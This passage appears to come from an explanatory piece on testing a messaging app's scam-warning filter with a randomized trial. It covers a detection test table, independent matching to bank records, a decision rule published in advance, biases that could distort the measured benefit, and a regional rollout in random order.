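| Do warnings appear in time? | Send 500 staged scam messages that the filter is known to flag | If all 500 warnings appear, a failure rate below 0.6% |
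| Where does the protection fail? | Trace the recorded victims in the filter group | Each case sorted into not scanned, not flagged, warned too late or warning ignored |

An independent body matches users to bank records and gives the company only the totals. Users waiting for the filter keep all the existing protections, such as the button for reporting scammers. The filter doesn't run on their messages, so no employee sees a warning and withholds it. If the filter works as hoped, about 620 people will lose money because of the six-month wait, and half of them will never tell their bank. The independent body therefore checks the results after three months and ends the wait early if the benefit is already clear.

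Before the trial starts, the company publishes its decision rule. It will keep the filter if recorded losses on the app fall by a statistically significant amount and false warnings stay below the limit. If losses from all scams don't clearly fall as well, it will say it hasn't ruled out that the scams moved elsewhere. It also commits to publishing the result either way.

The trial could still mismeasure the filter's benefit in two ways. People who saw a warning may be more likely to report a loss, which would hide some of the benefit, so the banks also count fraudulent payments they detected themselves. Scammers may also switch from protected users to unprotected ones, which would exaggerate the benefit. After the trial, the company therefore launches the filter for its other 33.8 million users region by region, in random order, and checks whether total losses fall in each region after its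 launch.
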